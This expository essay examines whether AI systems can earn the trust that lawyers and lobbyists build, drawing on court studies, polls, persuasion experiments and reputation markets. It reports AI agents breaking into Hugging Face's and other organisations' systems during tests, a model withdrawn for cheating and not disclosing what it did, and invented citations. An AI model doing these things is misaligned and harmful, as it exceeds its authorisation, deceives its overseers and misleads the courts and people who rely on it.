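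Experience still explained only a small part of the variation between lawyers. Ten more years of it lowered the chance of a prison or jail sentence by 1.7 percentage points, while the gap between lawyers near the top of the office and those near the bottom was 14 points. Some of that gap must be chance, but Abrams and Yoon could rule out chance as the whole explanation, so a talented beginner could evidently do better than a mediocre veteran. They also measure the gap in months of sentence, but they give two very different figures for it, 1.2 and 5.8, which makes that comparison unreliable.

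Random assignment rules out the choice of cases as the reason the long-serving lawyers did better, but it doesn't show what the reason was. Bad lawyers may have left the office early. Those who stayed had learned the law and dealt with the same prosecutors for years. Most felony cases in Las Vegas end in a plea bargain, and lawyers with ten more years' service were 3.7 percentage points less likely to have a client plead guilty to the original charge. Skill at negotiating would produce that result, but so would a reputation for being willing to go to trial, which is one of the advantages Galanter ascribes to repeat players.

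A different natural experiment began in Philadelphia in April 1993, when the city started assigning every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to its public defenders. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, followed about 3,100 of these defendants. Of those who started with an appointed lawyer, 26.2 percent received life sentences, compared with 19.5 percent of those who started with a public defender.

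Many defendants later changed lawyers, so this comparison understates the effect. Starting with a public defender raised the chance of having one later in the case by only 44 percentage points. If the first assignment affected sentences only through who ended up handling the case, the effect of actually having a public defender was

(26.2 − 19.5) ÷ 0.44 ≈ 15 percentage points

After adjusting for the defendants' characteristics, Anderson and Heaton found that public defenders reduced the chance of a life sentence by 16 percentage points, or 62 percent. Public defenders also cut murder convictions by 19 percent and expected time in prison by 24 percent, though their clients were just as likely to be found guilty of at least one charge. In *Make or Buy?*, Shem-Tov compared San Francisco defendants in the same case who had different kinds of lawyer, and found that public defenders reduced the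 chance of a prison sentence by 22 percent.

The appointed lawyers in Philadelphia had to have tried a certain number of serious cases before they could take one that might carry the death penalty, and the judges who appointed them were in a position to know them. But they lacked the support that public defenders had. Each public defender case had two salaried lawyers, with investigators and specialists in a defendant's background when needed, and the office could hire expert witnesses without asking a judge for money. Appointed lawyers worked largely alone for flat fees. Judges and lawyers whom Anderson and Heaton interviewed thought these conditions discouraged thorough preparation.

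Anderson and Heaton calculate that having a public defender in Philadelphia shortened sentences by about as much as 18 years of a lawyer's experience did in Las Vegas. The comparison is rough, since a murder trial gives a lawyer more to do than an ordinary felony case. But it suggests that preparation can make up for many years of experience. A capable AI could do a lot of preparation, such as reading the entire police file overnight, though it couldn't visit witnesses in person as the public defenders' investigators did.

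The Philadelphia data also give reason for caution about research on the Supreme Court. When Anderson and Heaton ignored the random assignment and used the ordinary statistical method, the public defenders' estimated effect on life sentences shrank to less than a third of its size, and the estimated effect on murder convictions vanished. Selection made the defenders look much less effective than they were, the opposite of the bias people usually worry about.

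### Where argument counts and where it doesn't

A judge who rules on a motion has written arguments from both sides and must often publish reasons, and a higher court can overturn the ruling if those reasons are bad. A committee chair does not work under these conditions, so an argument that nobody can answer is worth more in court than in a legislature, whoever wrote it. Shieh and colleagues cite research showing that Supreme Court opinions often include wording from the lawyers' briefs, and include more of it when the briefs are well written.

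The reasons judges give may not be what decided the case. In an experiment published in 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had American federal judges decide a simulated war crimes appeal. They varied whether precedent favoured the defendant and whether he came across as sympathetic. They found that sympathy affected the decisions but detected no effect of precedent. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and left out the defendant's character. The experiment included only about thirty judges, but a lawyer who knew what moved them would have known something that could not be learned from their published opinions.

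Much of the legal system also works without stated reasons. Juries don't explain their verdicts, and the Supreme Court seldom explains why it has turned down a petition. Abrams and Yoon cite estimates that about 90 percent of criminal cases end in guilty pleas and that two-thirds of civil cases end without a definitive ruling. The parties settle these disputes by private bargaining, where each side's reputation matters much as it does in lobbying. Better arguments still help, because both sides bargain based on what they expect a judge would do, but they help less if the other side doubts that whoever wrote them will ever appear in court.

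### How AI has done so far

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and published the results in 2025. The model followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done but the judges had not. By textbook standards it was the better judge, but an advocate who expected the judges to reason that way would have misread them. A newer model, or the same one with different instructions, might well predict the judges' behaviour correctly, since it could learn from the published results of the earlier experiment.

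AI has also made people better at legal work. In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which law students did realistic legal tasks with one of two AI tools or with none. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work and made them faster at most tasks. One tool, a general reasoning model, introduced some invented material. The other looked up legal sources before answering, and students who used it made about as many such errors as students without AI. The trial shows that AI helps with drafting, but the tasks were graded exercises with no opponent, so we can't tell from them how many more cases AI would help win.

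AI's most public failure in the courts has been inventing material. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, then stood by them. Fines didn't stop the practice, and in July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case for citing made-up cases and sent her order to the bodies that license them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court cases involving invented material. By the end of 2025 it had several hundred entries, many involving people without lawyers.

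False citations are weak evidence about the long-term limits of AI, because a person or a machine with a legal database can check within a minute whether a case exists. The penalties are better evidence about the role of reputation. A lawyer caught with a false citation may lose clients and her licence, and judges will read her next brief with suspicion. The model that wrote the citation has no clients or licence to lose, so the risk of losing them gives a judge no reason to trust its next brief.

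People who represent themselves have the most to gain from AI, because they would otherwise have no help. NBC News reported in 2025 on Lynn White, a tenant in California who used chatbots to help her overturn an eviction. Reporters look for successes like hers, and the list of invented citations records failures, so neither can show how such litigants do on average. A housing court could find out by offering an AI assistant to a random half of the tenants who come without a lawyer. A similar comparison in Philadelphia measured the effect of its public defenders.

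Members of the public don't seem to need an adviser with a track record. In three experiments with 288 people, published in 2025, Eike Schneiders and colleagues found that participants who didn't know who had written a piece of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. When they did know, they were about equally willing to act on either. They could tell the two apart somewhat better than chance, so the preference didn't come from complete confusion about the source. But the participants had no case of their own at stake, and willingness to follow advice is no evidence that the advice is right. A client's trust in an adviser also doesn't imply the trust of the judge who decides the case.

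### Who may speak and who must sign

Somebody with formal standing has to present an AI's arguments in court, however good they are. In American federal courts, people may conduct their own cases or appear through a lawyer. A friend without a licence can't speak for them, however well she knows the law. A company can't represent itself and has to hire a lawyer, so an AI acting through a company would still need one. States have similar rules, with exceptions such as small claims, and most also forbid unlicensed people to give legal advice tailored to someone's case.

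A lawyer must sign every paper filed in a federal civil case, or the party must if they have no lawyer. By signing, that person certifies that they have made reasonable inquiries and that the legal claims have a proper basis. So the judges in New York and Alabama could punish the lawyers without asking how ChatGPT worked.

In March 2025 Jerome Dewald, who was representing himself in an employment dispute, played a video to a New York appeal court because he found public speaking difficult. He had permission to play a video, but when a smartly dressed young man appeared on screen and began to present the argument, one of the judges asked who he was. Dewald explained that he had generated the man with AI, and she had the video switched off. Dewald then had to make the argument himself, though nothing prevented him from reading out words that AI had written.

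Admission to the Supreme Court's bar requires both formal standing and relationships. A lawyer must have belonged to a state's bar for at least three years and have two sponsors who are already members and know her personally. This is a formality for a human lawyer, but an AI could not meet either condition under the present rules, no matter how many cases it had studied. A lawyer already admitted could still immediately sign a brief the AI had written.

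## Trust that AI systems earn from their own users

A lobbyist or a lawyer earns trust one office or one judge at a time. A single AI model can talk to millions of people at once, so it might build in a month the record and relationships that take a person a whole career. If so, the claim that they take years to build would not apply to AI.

ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) reports that more than 1.2 billion people were using OpenAI's ChatGPT every week by December 2026, up from 100 million in November 2023, and that it had over 100 million paying customers, including businesses. Google and Meta each claim about a billion monthly users for their assistants. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that those counts aren't comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count, because a monthly count includes people who open an app only once in the month.

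Users also give a chatbot the time that a lobbyist struggles to get. A chief of staff who gives the veteran lobbyist fifteen minutes a month may spend ten minutes a day with a chatbot because it helps her with her own work. After ten months she would have spent 50 hours with it, which is Hall's estimate of the time needed to form a casual friendship. But Hall studied friendships between people, and hours spent with software may count for less.

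### What a million cases are worth

Copies of an AI model make the same mistakes, unlike lobbyists, whose mistakes are mostly their own. If a model wrongly counts every smallholding with a cow as a dairy, it will give inflated figures to every office that asks, in every state. A long track record is therefore weaker evidence of a model's reliability than it appears.

Statisticians correct for this by working out how many independent cases would be as informative as the n cases they have:

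effective cases = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The correlation between any two cases, ρ (rho), is 0 if an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely, and 1 if all cases go right or wrong together. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to stray from the true rate. The average of n independent cases, each with variance σ², has variance σ² ÷ n. If every pair of cases has correlation ρ, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, as if there were fewer independent cases.

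With a million cases and a ρ of 0.01, the effective number is

1,000,000 ÷ (1 + 999,999 × 0.01) ≈ 100

More users would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ:

| Cases observed | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 91 | 500 |
| 1 million | 10 | 100 | 999 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

As a rough comparison, the newcomer needed 299 correct figures to rule out an error rate of 1 in 100.

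These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured ρ for a chatbot's answers and 0.01 is an invented value. The formula also assumes that every pair of cases is equally correlated, that the model doesn't change, and that somebody finds out whether each answer was right, because answers that nobody checks add nothing to the record. In practice, two questions about dairies will be more closely correlated than a question about dairies and one about poetry, so a wider range of questions provides more evidence about a model than more people asking the same ones.

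An advantage of shared faults is that once one office notices the error about smallholdings, the developer can correct it for everyone, whereas a thousand lobbyists would have to be corrected individually.

Faults that appear only in unusual circumstances are more worrying. ρ could appear close to zero across a million ordinary conversations even if every copy would misbehave in the same rare situation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents had been exchanging messages, so they may have encouraged one another as well as sharing the same faults. Still, an employer would not expect 700 of 1,200 human contractors to join a crime like this within three days.

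### A month with a friendly chatbot

People can grow attached to a chatbot regardless of its track record. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the internal workings of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warmest joked, displayed emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own. Each participant got one version at random, so differences between the groups can't be due to friendlier people choosing friendlier chatbots.

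On scales of 0 to 100, people with the warm versions scored about 6 points higher than people with the cold ones for sadness when conversations ended, and 10 points higher for feeling understood. They scored nearly 3 points higher for reliance, which covered acting on the chatbot's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. At the end of the month, after at most three and a half hours with their chatbot in total, 44 percent of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to a chatbot only once, though people were not randomly assigned to these two groups.

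People became most attached to moderately warm versions. The researchers estimated that the typical commercial model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from Llama's normal manner to that level of warmth.

Although users became attached to the chatbot, they did not come to regard it more highly. They found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. They felt less understood from week to week, and they never rated the warm versions as more helpful. Some of the chatbots could remember earlier conversations, and users noticed, but this made little difference to most of the results. By contrast, shared history is a large part of the relationship between the veteran and the chief of staff.

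People answer the veteran's calls and believe his figures because they have a good relationship with him. The trial suggests that a chatbot can quickly make people want to talk to it, which helps with getting calls answered. It didn't test whether people would believe the chatbot on something that mattered, and the closest evidence it provides is a small rise in reliance.

### The protest over GPT-4o

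The clearest sign of attachment outside the laboratory came in August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and withdrew the older GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27 percent expressed a personal attachment, such as companionship. Others objected for practical reasons. They had learned the model's quirks and built their work around them, and they often wrote as if someone had taken away a trusted colleague. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted a much larger collection of posts, and about 30 percent of those it could classify concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a Japanese user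 who had "cried all morning".

These posts all come from people who cared enough to write them, so they can't show how common such feelings were. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, only 0.1 percent of users were choosing it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That share makes the model look less popular than it was, because only paying customers could choose it. If OpenAI meant 0.1 percent of its 900 million weekly users, about 900,000 people were still using GPT-4o, or nearly 2 percent of the 50 million or so individual subscribers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users began building their own imitations of the model.

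The protest may also have slowed OpenAI's growth. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026), citing The Information, says that growth slowed that autumn after the backlash and as competition increased, but nobody has separated the effects of the two.

A small minority of users thus got a large company to reverse a decision for about six months. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative ideation to other models. The company had a commercial reason to listen because these subscribers paid it every month. A committee chair would have no such reason to listen to users who liked the chatbot that wrote the dairy cooperative's memo, unless enough of them voted in her district.

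### Chatbots and elected officials in surveys

In some surveys the public trusts chatbots more than politicians. The best-known results come from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that ran several rounds of polling in 2025. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that only family doctors and public research institutions rank higher than chatbots.

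Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) describes the 58 percent differently, as the share of participants who trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests. It reports that 28 percent trusted elected officials to do so. These percentages don't show how many people trust the chatbot more. If each person either trusts or doesn't, between 30 and 58 percent of participants could have trusted the chatbot but not the officials. The organisation's own figure for trust in chatbots also varies, from 55 percent in the index to 50 percent in a Collective Intelligence Project post about emotional support.

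The samples from each country are also small. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* lists four rounds between March and August 2025, each with about 1,000 people. One round covered 68 countries, an average of about 15 people per country, which is far too few to compare trust in a chatbot with trust in any particular legislature.

People can trust a chatbot without wanting it to govern. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that about 38 percent of participants in the same round thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI* describes surveys in Britain and Japan in which people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly opposed to letting machines make democratic decisions.

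The wording of the trust question matters even more for lobbying, because people who say that their chatbot acts in their best interests are talking about an assistant that works for them. The chief of staff may trust the chatbot on her phone as she trusts her own researcher, but have no reason to trust a copy that works for the dairy cooperative. Her confidence in the model's competence might carry over to the copy, since both can count farms equally well, but she should not assume the copy is loyal to her.

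Politicians depend on voters, which gives an AI a more direct way to turn the public's trust into influence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, equal to 13 percent of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. The influence this gives an AI depends on how much it can change people's minds.

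### Winning one conversation

AI systems have become very good at changing minds in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human.

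The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. They also moved it 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, half of whom had held 10,000 or more such conversations. In a separate experiment, each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

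This counts against the part of the dependence claim that concerns tacit knowledge. If persuading strangers required a feel for people that only practice can teach, the canvassers should have been more persuasive.

The AI systems seem to have won largely by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to human length and speed, they only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. A typical AI conversation contained about 37 checkable factual claims, compared with about 12 under the limits. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. When more of a persuader's claims were false, people were barely more likely to feel that it had made things up.

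That method suits a stranger who will never look anything up. It is riskier with somebody who will use the claims in public and hear about it if one is wrong. Suppose that 98 percent of an AI's claims are true and that its errors are independent. The chance that a conversation contains at least one false claim is then

1 − 0.98³⁷ ≈ 53 percent

With 12 claims it is 22 percent. An AI that persuaded the chief of staff by citing a large number of facts would give her something false to repeat in more than half of their conversations, and she might remember those conversations longer than the others.

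The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had any measurable effect on a new decision to donate. A campaign could avoid this problem by holding its conversations just before an election. Regular conversations might also sustain the effect, but nobody has tested that.

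A lobbyist must still be believed next month, after the listener has heard from the other side. Each participant in these conversations heard from one persuader, a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI systems' lead may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. The veteran can give his farm count over the phone, and the chief of staff will accept it without 14 minutes of argument.

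### What the reputation attaches to

A track record is useful if it predicts what the same actor will do next. For a human lobbyist, that actor is obviously the person, but for an AI it could be one version of a model, the product people know by name, or the company that makes it.

The best evidence about a model version is its own record, but versions don't last long. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 was retired from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, four months after its release. At one case a week, a chief of staff would need seven months just to rule out an error rate of 1 in 10, so the model would be retired before she finished.

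An old model's record is still some evidence about its replacement, because the new model usually comes from the same developer and similar training. Suppose the chief of staff is certain that the old model was reliable and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the new one is too. If an unreliable model fails 1 time in 100, then by the formula that Macchiavello and Morjaria used for rose growers, she would need 156 good cases in a row to become 95 percent confident in the new model, which would take three years at one case a week.

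A user who trusts one model would be right to have doubts about its successor. OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model had strayed from its instructions too often, tended to cheat and didn't always disclose what it had done, TVN24 reported, relaying the Wall Street Journal. A spotless record for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, would have given users no warning of these problems. But OpenAI found them before release, which is some reason to judge an AI by how well its developer tests it.

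Most users' habits seem to be tied to the product rather than to a particular model. ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users in July 2025 to 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026, although OpenAI changed the models behind it several times. The #keep4o protesters were unusual in caring which model they got, though even they may not have been judging GPT-4o by its abilities. They called its successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, concluded that the models' empathy had not changed.

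People trust AI companies less than they trust chatbots. In the Collective Intelligence Project's index, 55 percent of people trust chatbots and about 34 percent trust AI companies. Some of that gap may come from the wording, since the survey asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests but whether companies do what is right. However, another survey also found low trust in the companies. *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a press release from the consultancy Veleonis, reports a May 2026 survey of 1,566 American voters. More of them viewed OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, negatively than positively. Asked which of eight technology companies they most trusted to develop AI responsibly, 59 percent chose none or were unsure.

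People trust the chatbot rather than the company behind it, which is a problem for an AI that needs to be believed in a legislature. Only the company can sign contracts, pay damages and lose business, which is what a chief of staff would look for in someone making a promise.

Reputation may also attach to AI as a whole. Trent (2026) argues in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* that the public treats AI as a single category, so one company's failure counts against all of them. Other technologies have suffered in this way. Germany, for example, decided to close all its nuclear power plants after the accident at Fukushima in Japan (IPS Journal, *Tech's own goal*). If AI is similar, even a system with a perfect record could lose trust because of a competitor's failure.

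### Trust after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face became public, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured security tests. If bad conduct by AI agents reduces public trust in AI, polls from the following months should show a decline.

Polls show little change in how Americans see AI's effect on society. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39 percent thought the effect was negative, up from 36 percent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The poll questioned 1,277 adults and had a margin of error of 3 points, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*. If the August sample was about as large, the margin of error on the change is nearly 4 points, so the rise could be chance. The August poll also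 came after the Hugging Face attack was public, which makes it a poor baseline for measuring the attack's effect on opinion.

CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62 percent of voters in an October Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, roughly the same share as in August 2025. AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked a company in the meantime, so one would expect this answer to have changed more than the others.

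Distrust of the people in charge was high both before and after the incidents. In August, Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) reported a CNBC poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust OpenAI's Sam Altman or Anthropic's Dario Amodei to expand the use of AI responsibly. In the Veleonis survey, taken in May, negative views already exceeded positive ones by 51 points for Altman and 33 for Amodei. Amodei called the public's attitude "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said its causes went back decades.

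Meanwhile people used chatbots more, though that doesn't necessarily mean they trusted them more. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users at the end of August and 1.2 billion by the end of October, according to ITHome. But Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6* reports that OpenAI had recently removed the limit on text messages for free accounts, which would attract users whatever they thought of the company. People also keep using banks and airlines they don't trust much.

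None of these polls asked about trust in a named AI product both before and after the incidents. The polling company Morning Consult could do so, because it regularly asks people in many countries whether they trust particular AI brands to do the right thing. The results in *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) run to the end of April, so they could serve as the baseline.

Ordinary users may have been sensible to carry on as before. The agents attacked companies most people had never dealt with, and did so during tests. The chatbot on people's phones kept answering questions as well as it had in June. A chief of staff deciding whether to rely on an AI agent in a negotiation has reason to take the incidents more seriously. Millions of good answers about recipes and spreadsheets are weak evidence of how an agent behaves when breaking a rule would help it succeed. The Hugging Face attack is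 one of the few cases where people have seen what an agent does in that situation.

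## Borrowing trust from people, firms and offices

A chief of staff wouldn't take an AI agent's word for the number of dairy farms, but she already takes the veteran lobbyist's word. If the AI counts the farms and the lobbyist passes on the figure, she will believe it because it comes from him, and the AI will have borrowed her trust in him.

The claim that nothing can substitute for having one's own connections and reputation is plainly false for people, who routinely rent connections and buy good names. It could still be roughly true of AI if little of the trust placed in a lender carried over to the AI, or if lenders set demanding conditions.

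### Connections for sale

The 24 percent fall in revenue after a senator's exit concerned aides who had become lobbyists. Egerod and McCrain (2023) studied the opposite move in *Lobbyists into Government*. They identified 815 American lobbyists, from 412 firms, who took jobs in Congress or a federal agency between 2001 and 2020.

When a lobbyist leaves for a Senate office, his firm loses his work but gains a connection in the Senate. Egerod and McCrain compared each firm that gained one with firms that had the same history of connections over the previous three years but gained none at that point. The newly connected firms' revenue rose by about 36 percent relative to the others, or roughly $320,000 a year. Clients can't have been paying for the departed lobbyist's own work, because he no longer did any for them.

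The 36 percent is a rough estimate based on 142 departures, and the data for the first six months are compatible with anything from about 12 to 78 percent. After a year the gain was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Ties to Congress seemed to be worth about twice as much as ties to agencies. An earlier draft, Egerod and McCrain (2018), *Lobbyists as Government Employees*, found a similar pattern at 35 firms whose lobbyists joined Donald Trump's first administration in early 2017. Revenue rose by 21 or 65 percent, depending on the method, and seemed to rise most at firms whose lobbyists had donated to Democrats, presumably because those firms had the fewest Republican connections to begin with.

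So a connection can benefit people not involved in it, such as the colleagues a lobbyist leaves behind and their clients. But the connected firms attracted no new clients. Their existing clients paid about a third more each, because the firms either charged more or did more work. Egerod and McCrain suggest that firms offer a new connection as a premium service to existing clients. If so, a company that wanted to put its AI's proposals before a senator might have to start as an ordinary client and wait before it could buy the best introduction.

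### What the word "donor" is worth

A group can also borrow standing from its own members. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, reports an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal organisation that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action emailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, asking each member to meet about a dozen of its local supporters, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The emails were the same except that a random third described the supporters as campaign donors and the rest called them constituents.

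The member or the chief of staff agreed to take part in 12.5 percent of the offices that knew about the donations (8 of 64) and in 2.4 percent of the others (3 of 127). These counts are small, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. When other senior staff were included, the figures were 18.8 and 5.5 percent. Revealing the donations led more important people to attend, but it didn't increase the number of meetings, since about half the offices in each group agreed to one.

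A few words about the visitors were enough, even though the email didn't say that any of them had given to that particular member, and they had no relationship with the office to mention. This counts against the time claim as far as access goes, because an AI that wanted a meeting could look for a dozen donors who already shared its view. They would have to be willing to go, and they would have to be real donors, since federal law forbids giving money in another person's name.

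Access of this kind may not achieve much. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the experiment, in equal proportions in the two groups, too few to show whether the better meetings helped. Donors also don't have an advantage everywhere. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, sent requests for public records to local governments in five states and found no evidence that officials favoured donors. Officials must by law answer such requests, whereas a chief of staff can choose whom to meet.

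### Buying a good name

An AI company could buy a respected lobbying firm instead of hiring it, and have its own AI do the work under the firm's name. Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled a market in which a firm's only asset is its name and customers can't see when the owner changes. Good names always find buyers, but some of those buyers are always bad firms. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, explain that this happens because a bad newcomer, unlike a good one, can't build a reputation of its own and so has a stronger reason to buy one.

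Suppose a good name brings in an extra $100,000 a year and an honest newcomer would need two years to earn one. Buying one would be worth $200,000 to her. A careless newcomer would never earn one, but if clients took three years to notice his carelessness, a bought name would be worth $300,000 to him and he would outbid her. If they noticed after one year, it would be worth only $100,000 to him, and she would outbid him. Secret sales of names therefore do the most harm where mistakes take a long time to discover, as they often do in politics.

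An owner who hopes to sell a firm's name still has reason to protect it, as in David Kreps's account. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001) presents a later model in which the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

A name can keep its value even when everyone knows it has been sold. Hakenes and Peitz give the example of German doctors, who sell their practices when they retire. Patients see at once that there is a new doctor, and learn within a visit or two whether she is any good. A bad doctor soon loses the most profitable patients, so good doctors will pay more for a practice that has many of them. Patients can work this out, which gives them a reason to stay and try the new doctor. According to a guidebook they cite, about 30 percent of privately insured patients leave after a change of doctor, so most stay. In *Observability and Sorting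 in a Market for Names*, Deb (2012) also finds that customers can rationally go on trusting a respected name after seeing it sold.

A chief of staff is worse off than a patient, because she may not discover for years that the new owner's farm counts are wrong. She also trusts the veteran more than his firm. If he sold the firm to an AI company and then retired, the company would lose much of what it had paid for. If he stayed on as an employee, her trust would probably survive the sale, but the company would still depend on him.

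A firm's name can give customers a reason to trust its AI, because the firm may have to pay when the AI gets something wrong. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Because the airline was liable, passengers could rely on what the chatbot told them without having to judge whether chatbots are reliable.

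### What the lender risks

The veteran who passes on an AI's farm count is staking his own relationship on it. Suppose, as before, that the chief of staff's trust is worth $380,000 to him. If 1 in 100 of the AI's figures is wrong, and she would drop him over any error, each figure he passes on costs him on average

0.01 × $380,000 = $3,800

If she would notice only one error in ten, the cost falls to $380. He will vouch for the figure if it is worth more than that to him, or if he can check it for less.

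Under this arrangement, the AI still has to earn the lobbyist's trust, but that is much easier than earning the chief of staff's. He may work with the AI for hours every week. He can test it on counties where he already knows the number of farms, and he makes money if it turns out to be good. The chief of staff has fifteen minutes a month and no particular reason to experiment. One lobbyist can also bring the AI's work to every office that trusts him. Much of the waiting that the time claim predicts would disappear.

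A lobbyist can lend his name to only so many of an AI's requests. In the model by Hirsch and colleagues, a lobbyist who brings a politician every request that pays is no more believable than the clients themselves. An AI that produced fifty plausible requests a day would give him many more chances to lose his credibility this way. And however many memos it wrote, he would still have only his usual fifteen minutes to present them.

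### A machine's words in human mouths and letters

A lobbyist who reads an AI's memo and then argues the case himself adds his own judgement. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) tested what happens when the human adds only a body and a voice, by training people to repeat a chatbot's words as they heard them through an earpiece.

In one experiment, 41 people each talked for ten minutes with what they believed was another participant, but a chatbot wrote the replies. Of the 21 who read the replies on a screen, 14 thought afterwards that they had talked to a machine. Only 3 of the 20 who heard the replies from a woman sitting opposite them thought so. But 15 of those 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script, and the group felt less comfortable than the people who had read from the screen, with an average of 3.4 on a 10-point scale against 5.5.

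Expectations made a great difference. When Corti and Gillespie told people that one of two speakers was voicing a machine, 18 out of 20 correctly picked out which one, as did all 21 people who talked by text. When they told others to expect someone either voicing a chatbot or pretending to be one, 22 out of 28 decided that the woman in front of them was pretending, compared with 11 out of 30 by text.

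These were small experiments with the crude chatbots of the time, whose replies often made little sense and took about five seconds to arrive. Corti and Gillespie thought the discomfort came largely from the chatbots' social blunders, which seem worse coming from a person than on a screen. A current model would make far fewer. But the chief of staff has known the veteran for fifteen years, so unlike the participants, she might notice if he stopped sounding like himself.

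AI can borrow trust more easily in letters, because the reader never sees who wrote them. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner had students write to legislators about six issues, including guns, taxes and policing, and used those letters to train GPT-3 to write similar ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that the response rates differed by only about 2 percent overall. There was no significant difference on three of the issues, and on the other three the response rate was about 4 percent lower for GPT-3's emails.

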